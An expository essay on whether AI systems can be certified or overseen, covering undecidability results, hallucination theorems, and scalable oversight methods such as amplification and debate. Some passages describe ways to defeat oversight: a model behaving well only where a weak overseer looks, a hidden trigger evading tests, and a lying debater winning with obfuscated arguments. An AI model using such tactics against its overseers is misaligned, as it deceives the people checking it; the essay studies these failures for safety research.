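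Ruth is therefore no better able than a program to approve every possible update in advance. But developers can restrict the updates they allow. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem may not apply if a system can make only a small, fixed set of changes, though the system would then lose some of its ability to improve itself. Developers can also halt the system after each change and check the new version before it resumes.

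### Supervisors who need supervisors

Gumbau Mezquita argues that when a simple tool cannot check an AI system, using a stronger AI system as the supervisor only moves the problem to the supervisor. To check everything that a fully general system might do, the supervisor must be just as general, so it is just as hard to certify. A third system could supervise the second, and a fourth the third, but any finite chain has an uncertified supervisor at the top.

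Gumbau Mezquita also considers weaker overseers, typically a human or a smaller model. Such an overseer can examine only a limited part of the system's behaviour, so the system can behave well there and badly elsewhere. On this view, scalable oversight methods such as debate face a dilemma, because an overseer weak enough to be certified will miss violations, and it is impossible to certify one strong enough to catch them.

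The dilemma depends on two assumptions that need not hold. One is that a weaker overseer judges a system only by its outputs on a finite set of inputs, as in testing or when a person reviews samples of a model's work. But an overseer may also read the code. Someone who sees that a simple program has no instruction to open the safe knows, without running any tests, that it never will. A small program can also check a proof about a much larger one.

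The argument also assumes that every supervisor keeps modifying itself in ways that could make it unreliable, which a fixed checking program does not do. People do change as they learn, forget and get tired, so putting a person at the top of the chain does not provide the missing certificate. But a supervisor without a certificate may still be reliable. Gumbau Mezquita makes a similar point about self-modifying systems, which may be safe even if no algorithm can guarantee it.

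### Choosing systems that can be checked

The main reply to all these theorems is that they concern every possible program, while engineers need to understand only the ones they build. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge made this point to Alfonseca and colleagues in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. CSER adds that a highly capable AI system need not run arbitrary programs, because the problems people want it to solve are not arbitrary.

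Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this, arguing that existing methods of verification work only for highly restricted programs, and that a system for tackling epidemics, poverty or climate change could not be restricted in this way. This is a judgement about engineering, which their theorem neither supports nor refutes. CSER accepts that complex systems can have unintended consequences even when they are predictable in principle.

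A heater controller shows how much the design matters. The safety rule is that the heater must never be on for more than ten minutes at a time. This property is undecidable for arbitrary programs, because a program could keep the heater off while it ran another program, T, and then switch the heater on permanently if T stopped. It would break the rule if and only if T stopped.

Now suppose we allow only controllers that consist of a small table. Once a minute, the controller receives a reading of "cold" or "warm" and sets the heater for the next minute. It has eleven states, numbered 0 to 10, and starts in state 0 with the heater off. The table is as follows:

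| State | Reading | Heater | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Warm | Off | 0 |
| 0 to 9 | Cold | On | One higher |
| 10 | Cold | Off | 0 |

The full table has 22 entries. Each entry that turns the heater on raises the state by one, and each entry that turns it off resets the state to 0. The state therefore always equals the number of minutes the heater has been on without a break. No entry turns the heater on from state 10, so the heater never runs for more than 10 minutes at a time.

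This check covers every possible sequence of readings, even if the controller runs forever, and a person or a program can do it. It is short because the controller can do very little. If we added thirty on/off memory cells to record the household's habits, the number of states would grow about a billionfold, and nobody could read the table. The check also covers only the rule as written, and the rule's ten minutes may be too long if the heater is faulty.

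### Machines that always halt

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes applying the same idea to AI systems. Developers would start with a few components and operations that they had proved safe, then combine them only in ways that preserve safety. This could produce infinitely many systems, all guaranteed to be safe. Melo and colleagues also want every system to stop after a finite number of steps.

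Their simplest example is a neural network with a fixed number of layers, which always finishes after a fixed number of steps. They assume that there is already a *judge function*, a program that decides whether a given output is acceptable for a given input. If the input has L bits, a checker can run the network on all 2<sup>L</sup> possible inputs and apply the judge function to each output. This works in principle, but even a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 bits, and the number of possible images, which has 237 digits, is far too large to check them all.

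An easier method is to run the judge function on each output the network produces. If the judge function rejects an output, the system returns a standard answer known to be acceptable. Nobody has to predict what the network will do, but the system is slower and sometimes gives a useless answer.

Loops can break the guarantee that a system will stop. A language model produces text piece by piece until it generates an end marker, which it might never do, so developers set a maximum length. But an AI agent may call the model repeatedly, and this outer loop needs its own limit. Melo and colleagues suggest a step counter that eventually forces the whole system into one of perhaps 32 final states, few enough for human specialists to analyse. They describe 2<sup>80</sup> steps as a tractable limit, but running that many at a billion steps a second would take about 38 million years.

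Knowing that a program always stops is also not enough to make its other properties decidable, although Melo and colleagues write as if it were. A program that takes a number n and reports whether T has stopped within n steps always finishes, but no procedure can tell, for every T, whether the program will answer "yes" for any n. Pérez-Acle uses a similar example to show that the range of possible inputs must be limited too. Stopping is not necessary either, since the heater controller can run forever and still be easy to check.

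Gumbau Mezquita objects that a guarantee for one finite system does not extend to finite systems of every size. A theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950 implies that no procedure can settle all such general claims. But again, particular claims can still be proved. The argument about the heater, for example, works for a limit of twenty minutes or a thousand, though a longer limit needs a larger table.

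Pérez-Acle measured how many safe systems a strict checker rejects. He used small models with a fixed number of states and a very simple test that accepted a model only if it contained no forbidden operation. The test never accepted an unsafe model. It accepted 71.9% of the safe models with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. More sophisticated checkers can do better, and some are already in use. Linux, for example, has one that accepts extension programs only if it can prove them safe.

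Melo and colleagues acknowledge that making safety decidable does not make a system safe, and that the main practical problem is defining the judge function. "This advice will not hurt anyone" is much harder to state precisely than "the heater runs for at most ten minutes." People have to supply or approve the judge function's definition, and a mistake in it would pass every check described here.

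## Proofs that language models must make mistakes

The theorems so far concern programs that check other programs. Some researchers have tried to prove something similar about language models, the systems behind chatbots. They argue that these models must sometimes *hallucinate*, or produce plausible but false statements, however well developers train them. Whether this would mean that a person must check the output depends on what makes the errors inevitable.

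### A truth that contradicts every model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, treat a language model as a program that accepts any text and always returns text. They assume a truth function, which gives the single correct answer to every question. Developers train the model on questions paired with their correct answers, and each new example puts the model in a new *state*. By their definition, the model hallucinates if, in every state, it answers at least one question incorrectly.

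Xu and colleagues' main theorem covers any *computably enumerable* set of models, meaning one that a program can list one by one, even if the list never ends. All current language models belong to such a set, because their running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. They prove that for any such set there is a computable truth function on which every state of every model is wrong infinitely often.

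The proof is a diagonal argument. Suppose the answers are whole numbers and the list begins with these four models, each in a single state:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **4** | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Model 2 | 5 | **3** | 1 | 6 |
| Model 3 | 4 | 0 | **8** | 2 |
| Model 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 | **0** |
| Truth A | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| Truth B | 5 | 8 | 9 | 7 |

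Truth A adds one to each number on the diagonal, so Model 1 is wrong about question 1, Model 2 about question 2, and so on. A model can still be right about other questions, as Model 4 is about questions 1 and 2. Truth B makes every model wrong infinitely often. For question 2 it adds one to the larger of the first two models' answers, for question 3 to the largest of the first three, and so on. Model 2 is right about question 1 but wrong about every question after that.

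A program can calculate either truth function by generating the list, running the models and adding one. Such a program answers all these questions correctly, but it is not on the list. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove a stronger version, in which every computable model makes mistakes on the same truth function. No program can compute that function, because the program would itself be a computable model that makes no mistakes.

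These truth functions are unusual because they depend on the models' answers, whereas the boiling point of water is the same whatever answer a model gives. Xu and colleagues argue that their result applies to the real world because their formal world is part of it. It does apply to some questions, such as "Which number is one more than the number you are about to give?", which no model can answer correctly. But the theorem does not show that a model must be wrong about chemistry.

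### When the rows are people

The table can list people instead of models. If person 1 answers question 1, person 2 answers question 2, and so on, Truth A makes each of them wrong at least once. This holds even if Lucas and Penrose are right that human minds are not computable. The truth function may then not be computable either, but it still exists. The claim about infinitely many errors holds only for people who live forever.

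Ruth, the reviewer in the earlier examples, cannot correctly answer the question "Will you answer 'no' to this question?" If she answers "yes", she is wrong because she didn't answer "no". If she answers "no", she is wrong because the correct answer was "yes". As with Ruth's Gödel program, a colleague can get the answer right about Ruth but would fail on the same question about themselves.

The table still applies to Ruth when she uses a language model, because her final answers make up one row. Xu and colleagues likewise say that a group of models amounts to a single model.

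They nevertheless conclude that language models cannot make safety-critical decisions automatically without external aids, such as programmed restrictions, knowledge bases and human control. They reason that the theorem covers only models that learn the truth from examples, whereas an aid may supply other information about the truth.

The diagonal argument fixes a system's answers and then chooses a truth that contradicts them. This doesn't work if the system's answers change with the truth, as they do when it reads an accurate thermometer to report how warm Ruth's office is. If Ruth can read the thermometer, she is a useful check on a model that cannot. If she sees only the question and the model's answer, the argument applies to her answers too. The theorem therefore supports giving a system access to evidence, which a person may or may not have.

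Xu and colleagues also argue that people are essential because safety-critical decisions require empathy and ethical judgement, which are very hard to compute. That may be true, but the theorem does not support it.

### Infinitely many errors can be rare

Suzuki and colleagues accept that the errors are inevitable but deny that this matters in practice. Suppose people ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is right about only the first 20 questions is wrong about infinitely many, yet it gives a wrong answer less than once in a million times.

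Training can provably make the probability of error as small as we like, whatever the truth function is. This requires enough training questions, drawn at random from the same source as the later ones, with correct answers. The proof uses a deliberately crude learner that memorises the answers to short questions and returns empty text for everything else.

"Enough" can be an enormous number. With 27 characters (the letters and a space), there are about 4 × 10<sup>28</sup> possible texts of length 20. Suzuki and colleagues show that, without further assumptions, no learner could do much better in the worst case. They do not recommend using their memoriser. They argue that if a model hallucinates too often, the cause must lie in its data or its algorithm, because the diagonal argument allows the error rate to be tiny.

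They acknowledge that whether a tiny error rate is acceptable depends on the use. But an overseer needs to know how often a system is wrong about the questions people actually ask, and how much harm the mistakes do. The diagonal theorem gives no information about either, so it cannot show whether Ruth or the model is more reliable.

### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why language models make errors on ordinary questions. They asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

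Their explanation begins with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. The result is a *base model*. Kalai and colleagues compare producing true statements with the simpler task of sorting statements into true and false. Their sorting test consists half of true statements from the training text and half of false ones picked at random. To use the model as a sorter, we label a statement "true" if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They prove that:

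error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid statements and E is the number of false ones. For birthdays, V/E is very small because 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. The last term, δ, measures *calibration* and is small if the statements labelled "true" have about the same total probability in the model as in the training text. It is usually small for base models, because otherwise raising or lowering those probabilities would improve the model's imitation of the text.

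If the sorter labels many false statements "true", the model gives each of them a substantial probability, so it will sometimes write them. If the sorter labels many true statements "false", a calibrated model must still put about the right total probability on everything labelled "false". The true statements in that group can hold very little of that probability, so most of it goes to false ones.

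Birthdays have no pattern to learn, so a model can know only the ones it has seen. Kalai and colleagues use a method that Turing devised to estimate how many it has not seen. If a birdwatcher records 100 sightings, and 20 are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect a base model to be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays.

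Ruth would do no better at guessing strangers' birthdays, but she could admit that she doesn't know them, and a model can do the same. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of answers, a calculator and the reply "I don't know" would never hallucinate, and they write that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models". This is compatible with the theorem of Xu and colleagues, which applies to models that must eventually answer questions outside their training data. Xu and colleagues also accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates.

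Later training could teach models to abstain, but developers usually judge them by tests that give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". On such tests, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. They compare the models to students who bluff in exams. Students also learn outside school that bluffing can have bad consequences, but developers mostly assess models with exams.

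Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in each question. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If t is 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model with 80% confidence would lose a point on average by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1), so it should abstain. At 95% confidence, it would gain half a point on average and should answer.

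The paper therefore recommends better scoring and does not argue that people must check every answer. An employer who paid reviewers for each verdict and never penalised mistakes would also encourage them to guess.

### A fixed amount of work

Another argument concerns how much arithmetic a model can do. Language models read and write *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The usual design, called a transformer, represents each token as a list of d numbers and compares every token with every other. In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) calculate that a prompt of N tokens therefore takes about N² × d operations, regardless of its content. On their computer, the small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct always performed 109,243,372,873 operations for a prompt of 17 tokens.

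Sikka and Sikka argue that a model cannot correctly carry out a task that needs more operations than this. For example, there are 1,048,576 ways to write a string of 20 characters using only two different characters, so listing them all takes more than a million steps. Their theorem is that a model will unavoidably hallucinate if its prompt contains a task of size n, smaller than N, whose difficulty grows as n³ or faster. The proof relies on a 1965 result by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns that some problems can be solved only with substantially more time.

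The theorem does not follow from that result. One of the paper's own examples is multiplying two tables of numbers, each with n rows and n columns. The schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications. But a prompt that includes both tables has at least 2n² tokens, so by Sikka and Sikka's formula the model performs at least 4n⁴ × d operations, which is more than the schoolbook method needs.

A model also doesn't have to hallucinate when a task is too hard, because it can decline. Kalai and colleagues treat "I don't know" as a valid reply when a model is asked to break a code. Sikka and Sikka count even a correct answer as a hallucination if the model reached it without doing the necessary computation, a standard that would also make a person's correct guess a hallucination.

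The largest gap in the argument is that a model does more computation as it writes more tokens. *Reasoning models* write out intermediate steps before they answer. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" and answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. The model receives the word in pieces such as "EEP" and "SEE" rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out letter by letter and found one D.

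Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models avoid the limit. They argue that each step still has the same bound, and that developers allow far too few tokens for many complex tasks. But a bound on each step does not limit what a long series of steps can compute, just as a person can work out a long multiplication on paper by doing a little at a time. The number of tokens is a real limit, but people have a similar one. Writing out a million strings by hand, at one every ten seconds, would take about four months without a break.

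### Whether a human checkpoint would help

Sikka and Sikka also apply their argument to checking answers. The travelling salesperson problem is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. Anyone can check that a route is shorter than 1,000 kilometres by adding up the distances. Sikka and Sikka say that a model using no shortcuts must compare a route with every other route to check that it is the shortest. For 20 cities there are about 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> routes, so they conclude that one AI agent cannot in general verify another's answer.

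*Human Checkpoints for Review and Judgment in the Age of AGI*, a post on the European Commission's online platform Futurium, discusses a Gizmodo article about this kind of limit. The post argues that if AI agents cannot reliably complete or verify complex work, full automation is not a responsible goal, and people must review the output at set points. This is the writer's personal view, not Commission policy.

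The argument is missing the premise that people can do the verification. At one route per second, a person would need nearly two billion years to compare all the routes through the 20 cities. Even the 109 billion operations that the small model performs on a 17-token prompt would take a person almost 3,500 years at one per second. A brain does far more than one thing per second, but people cannot direct all of that activity at adding up distances.

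Cognitive scientists commonly assume that such limits apply to all human thought. *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* explains that under this assumption, called the *tractable cognition thesis*, people can have only those mental abilities that they can exercise in a realistic amount of time, because their resources are limited.

Using a better method helps far more than changing the checker. In 1962, Michael Held and Richard Karp published a method that finds the shortest route without comparing every route. It works out the best way to visit each small group of cities and reuses these results for larger groups. For 20 cities this takes roughly 400 million steps. A laptop can do them in seconds, but a person doing one step per second would need about 13 years. A language model that can run programs can use this method. Sikka and Sikka accept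 that several models together, or a model combined with other tools, can do more than one model alone.

Larger problems can still be too hard for every known method, but a problem's difficulty in the worst case does not reliably predict its difficulty in ordinary cases. Computer scientists do not know whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve, a question known as P versus NP. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) argues that AI and other advances have already delivered most of the benefits we would expect if the answer were yes, without breaking encryption.

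People can provide some of what the Futurium post calls for: a record of the decision's purpose, the alternatives they rejected, the risks they tolerated and who made the final judgement. A manager can decide that a delivery route must avoid a school without knowing whether the route is the shortest possible. Keeping such a record is a sensible way to assign responsibility, and would be just as sensible if models could verify everything, but it would not reveal a shorter route if one existed.

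### The Ingenia theorem

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) consider how hard it is to create a human-like model, rather than the mistakes a finished model makes. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants a program that behaves like a person. She has perfect data about how people behave in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

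The standard for success is low. Suppose that in each situation a person might show any of 4 out of 100 possible behaviours. A program that picks at random will choose a human-like behaviour 4% of the time. Dr Ingenia's program has to beat 4% by only a small margin, and her method needs only a small chance of producing such a program. Both the margin and the chance may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than one divided by some fixed power of n, the number of bits needed to describe a situation. The program's length is also limited.

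Van Rooij and colleagues prove that this task is *intractable*, here meaning that the time required grows so fast with n that no method is practical for complex situations. Like most such results, this one depends on the widely believed but unproved assumption that a large class of hard problems has no fast solution. The proof uses another problem, in which someone receives samples of data and a guarantee that either a short, fast program predicts the data perfectly or no short program predicts it noticeably better than a coin toss. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling these two cases apart is intractable.

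Now suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. We could use it to tell the two cases apart as follows:

1. Run the method on the data several times to get several programs.
2. Test each program on fresh samples and keep the best one.
3. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, a perfect program exists. If not, no short program can do noticeably better than chance.

This would be a fast solution to an intractable problem, so no such learning method exists. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that human-level AI is not inevitable in the near future, and that systems that seem human-like are "decoys" that differ greatly from people under rigorous testing. They do not discuss oversight, but if they were right, a model could not stand in for a human overseer by learning from records of what overseers do.

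Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof changes its assumption about the data partway through. Dr Ingenia's data is introduced as a record of human behaviour, but the proof allows any data that a fast program can generate, including data that looks nothing like human behaviour. The theorem therefore shows that no fast method can learn from every such source, but not that human behaviour is one of the sources these methods fail to learn from.

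Guerzhoy points out that the same proof would work if we replaced human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. It would then show that no program can feasibly learn to classify those images, even though programs have done this successfully since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones. As with the theorems about safe programs, a problem can be hard in general but easy in particular cases, such as factoring a 1 followed by 300 zeros.

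One possible repair is to argue that people can follow any algorithm, so their behaviour includes patterns that no fast method can learn. Guerzhoy replies that people have limited working memory and usually need pen and paper for long calculations. If the data includes what they write down, learning may become much easier. If someone encrypts a message with a secret key that the data leaves out, nobody can learn to predict the result, but that shows little about human intelligence.

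This objection is convincing, but Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that machines can learn to behave like people, so the original question remains open.

### Children as a counterexample

Children learn to behave like people from a few years of experience. This is consistent with the theorem, because the theorem concerns methods that work on every source of data, and children don't have such a method. If we replaced everything a child hears with the output of a strong encryption program, the child would not learn to predict it.

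Children are better evidence against applying the theorem to human behaviour, because they show that a learner with limited time can acquire that behaviour if it starts in the right state. Guerzhoy calls this starting advantage an *inductive bias*, a built-in tendency to learn some patterns more easily than others. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that all human thinking may be tractable, and say the difficulty is finding a program that reproduces it. They could reply that evolution took a very long time to produce the infant brain and that engineers do not know how to copy it. That is a reasonable doubt about engineering, but evolution also had limited resources, so it cannot have solved a problem that is intractable in every form.

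### What an evaluator can learn from tests

An evaluator also tries to learn about a model's behaviour from samples. How hard this is depends on what the evaluator wants to know.

Estimating how often a model fails is fairly easy if the evaluator has test questions that resemble those in real use and a reliable way to mark the answers. A model that fails one time in 1,000, for example, would get through 3,000 tests without a failure only about 5% of the time. The Ingenia proof depends on this kind of testing being easy, since step 2 measures each program's accuracy on fresh samples.

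Predicting what the model will do on each new input is much harder. Van Rooij and colleagues note that any finite set of observations is consistent with infinitely many functions. Suppose a model behaves well unless the prompt contains one particular 12-digit number. An evaluator who tried a million different 12-digit numbers would have a one-in-a-million chance of trying the one that triggers bad behavior. If they missed it, their results would be the same as for a model that always behaves well.

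Working out the process behind the behaviour is also hard. Against Professional Philosophy's *intractability in cognitive science further problems for mechanism* (2025) describes theorems by Patricia Rich and colleagues about another fictional scientist, Dr Conjectura. Dr Conjectura looks for an explanation that fits her observations and her background assumptions about how the mind works, and that is no longer than a given length. Rich and colleagues prove that this task is intractable in general. An evaluator who tries to explain a model's answers faces much the same task.

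Guerzhoy's objection also matters here. Real models are not arbitrary functions, and an evaluator may know how developers trained them or be able to examine their internal workings. Such information can rule out many explanations that fit the answers equally well. An evaluator who sees only the answers has to assume that the model's behaviour follows a simple pattern, and a model with a hidden trigger violates that assumption.

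## Debate and amplification: judging answers one could not find

An evaluator who cannot work out a model's behaviour from its answers could have models lay out their reasons in pieces small enough for a person to check. Amplification and debate are two methods of scalable oversight that work this way. Both split a large question into smaller ones until they reach *leaf questions*, which a person can answer directly. The person must be reliable on leaf questions, but does not need to know the answer to the large question or even be able to recognise it.

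### Splitting a question

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed amplification for tasks that no single person can do or judge, such as setting economic policy. A person receives a question, thinks of a smaller question that would help, and passes it to a copy of the model. After several such exchanges, the person answers the original question. The developers then train the model to give that answer directly.

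At first the model's answers are random, so the person does all the work and the model learns only to copy answers to easy questions. The person can then use the model's answers to work through slightly harder questions, which the model also learns to answer. If all goes well, the model eventually gives roughly the answers that an enormous team of copies of the person would reach by dividing up the work. No member of this team has to read everything. To find the main risks in a hundred-page design, the team could keep splitting the question until each piece concerned a few lines.

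Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five toy tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. A hand-written program, rather than a person, split the questions. The model needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split questions, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. They acknowledge that this does not show whether people can split interesting real-world questions.

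Amplification needs a person because nothing outside the process defines a good answer, and combining the parts usually involves value judgements as well as facts. Li and colleagues similarly argue that somebody must have the authority to set the goal. But amplification also relies on the person to get the small steps right.

If each question splits into three parts and there are five levels of splitting, there are 3<sup>5</sup> = 243 leaf questions. If Ruth, the reviewer in the earlier examples, answers them all and has an independent 1% chance of error on each, the chance that every leaf is right is 0.99<sup>243</sup>, or about 9%. Someone must also split each of the 121 questions above the leaves and recombine the answers. With the same error rate there, the chance that all 364 steps are right is below 3%.

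How much this matters depends on how the final answer uses the parts. If every part must be right, one wrong leaf can make the final answer wrong. Redundancy could reduce this risk. If three people answered each leaf separately and voted, the majority would be wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. The chance that all 243 leaves are right would then rise to 93%, or to 99.8% with five people.

Another option is to split each question into three separate lines of evidence and take the majority answer. If nobody makes a mistake in combining them, the error rate falls from 1% at the leaves to about 0.03% one level up and less than one in a million two levels up.

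Neither repair helps with correlated errors. If everyone gets the same 1% of questions wrong, the chance of getting every leaf right is still about 9%.

### The rules of debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, gave these rules for debate:

1. Two debaters receive the same question and each states an answer. They may choose the same one.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
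3. A judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information.
4. One debater's gain is the other's loss.

Developers would use the verdicts to train the models. Afterwards, a model could simply answer questions without holding a debate.

The debaters may be models or people, and papers often call them Alice and Bob. In an example from Irving and colleagues, the question is where the judge should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge may have known nothing about either point before the debate. If Alice had switched to Hawaii instead of objecting, she should have lost, because Bali was already a good enough reply to Alaska.

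### What the debate theorem proves

To find out how much a judge could settle this way, Irving and colleagues replaced the person with a program that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Without help, this judge can settle only questions whose answers it can compute. With one statement from a model, it can also settle questions whose answers are easy to check, such as whether a number has a factor below 1,000,000. With a statement and a reply, it can settle whether a proposal survives every possible objection.

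If the number of statements can grow with the length of the question, then for every problem in *PSPACE* there is provably a polynomial-time judge that reaches the right verdict when both debaters play as well as possible. *PSPACE* is the set of problems that a computer can solve, given any amount of time, with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.

The proof uses the fact that every PSPACE problem can be written as a game between two players, Alice and Bob. The question becomes whether Alice, who moves first, can ensure that the finished game passes a quick test, whatever moves Bob makes. The debaters play the game and the judge runs the test.

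One of the paper's examples is counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are really 25. She must also give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to 26. There are 15 primes up to 50, so if she is truthful about that half, she has to claim 11 for the other, where there are only 10. Bob picks the half with the false count, and Alice must split it again. The extra prime has to go somewhere each time:

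| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 26 | 25 |
| 51 to 100 | 11 | 10 |
| 76 to 100 | 5 | 4 |
| 89 to 100 | 3 | 2 |
| 95 to 100 | 2 | 1 |
| 98 to 100 | 1 | 0 |
| 98 to 99 | 1 | 0 |
| 99 | 1 | 0 |

The judge only has to check that the counts add up at each step and that 99 is not prime. If Alice had told the truth, Bob would have had no false count to pick. For the primes up to a 300-digit number, the debate would take about 1,000 rounds, although nobody could list those primes.

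### Why one path is enough

All the possible debates on a question form a tree. If a debate lasts ten statements and there are ten options for each, the tree contains ten billion debates, and the judge reads one of them. That debate is good evidence about the whole tree only if both debaters choose their strongest statement every time. Irving and colleagues compare debate to the board game Go. An amateur who could not say which opening move is better can still watch two strong players finish the game and count the score. A game between two beginners would reveal much less about the opening.

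Reading one path also changes which of the judge's errors matter. In the amplification example, random slips can add up over 243 leaves. In a debate, Ruth answers a single leaf, so a random error rate of 1% spoils only about 1% of debates. But a liar needs only one leaf that Ruth always gets wrong, and can steer the debate towards it. If 1% of leaves are like that, a tree with 243 leaves has two or three on average.

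### Whether the truth is easier to defend

The theorem applies to debaters with unlimited computing power, but real debaters may fail to find the winning reply even when one exists. Irving and colleagues therefore rest the practical case for debate on a separate claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They do not prove this claim, and they say whether it holds in a particular setting is an empirical question. They describe the PSPACE results as analogies only.

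In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) write that the method requires two models with the same abilities and the right incentives, one of which must be truthful. Chen and colleagues are especially concerned about truthfulness, because it depends on lies being harder to tell than to refute.

### Flaws that neither side can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes how a dishonest debater can win with an *obfuscated argument*, which contains a flaw that neither the judge nor the honest debater can locate. Its simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. Fast tests can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors, so both debaters can know that RSA-2048 is not prime.

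Alice claims that it is prime anyway. A number that is not prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so Alice divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. (Barnes and Christiano use two ranges, but the idea is the same.) Exactly one of her ten claims is false, and Bob can't tell which without knowing roughly where the factor is. If he guesses, he has about one chance in ten of being right, and if he is right, Alice splits that range into ten more. Getting down to a single number would take about 308 rounds. If Bob ever picks a range with no factor in it, Alice wins because her claim about that range is true.

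Bob can object that one of the ten claims must be false even though he does not know which. But a liar can make the same objection to an honest argument. Suppose Bob defends the fast test by proving a lemma and then showing that the test is reliable if the lemma is true. Alice can reply that one of the two steps must be wrong, although she cannot say which. In both debates, the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater thinks is probably sound and the other thinks has a flaw somewhere. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, and so is almost every step in the dishonest one.

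Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat debate, because the two arguments look so different. They had more trouble with physics questions, for which they give a general recipe. Alice picks a relevant sub-claim that is probably true if her answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. She then argues as though it were true, and repeats this many times. If her answer is wrong and she uses ten unrelated sub-claims, the chance that all ten are true is about one in 1,000. At least one is therefore almost certainly false, but she does not know which.

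Barnes and Christiano found the problem in debates between people, so humans and AI systems share the limit. Replacing Bob with a human expert would not remove it. They concluded that we can trust an argument only if a random search would probably find a flaw when its conclusion is wrong. The argument must therefore be short, or robust enough that its conclusion holds unless it has many flaws.

In terms of complexity theory, they had hoped to verify everything in PSPACE and more. With debaters limited to polynomial time, they now expect to trust only conclusions in the class MA. Roughly, these are conclusions with a proof short enough for a checker, who may toss coins, to verify in a reasonable time.

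Honest arguments can also be hard to judge. In Barnes and Christiano's worked examples, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a leaf to favour the honest debater, which they thought was probably unreasonable. They also point out that an expert may be right to be 90% sure of something without being able to break the reasons into steps a layperson could check. The expert's confidence may come from long experience rather than a chain of simpler facts.

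### Writing out every step

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) avoid obfuscated arguments by requiring Alice to write out her whole argument in small steps. They model the person as an oracle, as Chiodo and colleagues do, and this *human oracle* answers small questions. Wherever the argument depends on human judgement, Alice predicts the oracle's answer. Bob then names one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

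If the argument has T steps, an honest debater needs only slightly more than T steps of computation to win, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The human oracle also doesn't have to answer more questions as T grows. Alice can no longer hide a flaw by making a large claim about a range of numbers. To argue that RSA-2048 is prime by ruling out factors, she would have to write out a separate check for each possible factor, which she could never finish.

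The simplest version of debate assumes that people always give the same answer to the same question, but another version allows them to disagree. In the paper's example, a model reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves out any study with a clear methodological flaw. Suppose Alice leaves out a study and predicts that 75% of human raters would find such a flaw in it. If Bob objects, the judge asks raters about that study, and Alice wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to 75%.

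Small errors in Alice's predictions can add up over a long argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number K. If no probability changes by more than some amount, the probability of the final result must change by less than K times that amount. The number of human answers needed grows in proportion to K².

This rules out arguments like the one with 243 leaves, if every leaf has to be right. Lowering each leaf's chance of being right from 100% to 99% lowered the whole argument's chance from 100% to about 9%, so K must be more than 91. K² is then over 8,000, so asking about all 243 leaves would take fewer questions.

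The number of human answers needed does not grow with the length of the argument, but it can still be very large. Even with K = 1, the published procedure requires about 20 million human answers to the disputed question, because it compares two probabilities to within 1/600. Nobody would run it this way in practice, and a more careful proof might show that far fewer answers are enough.

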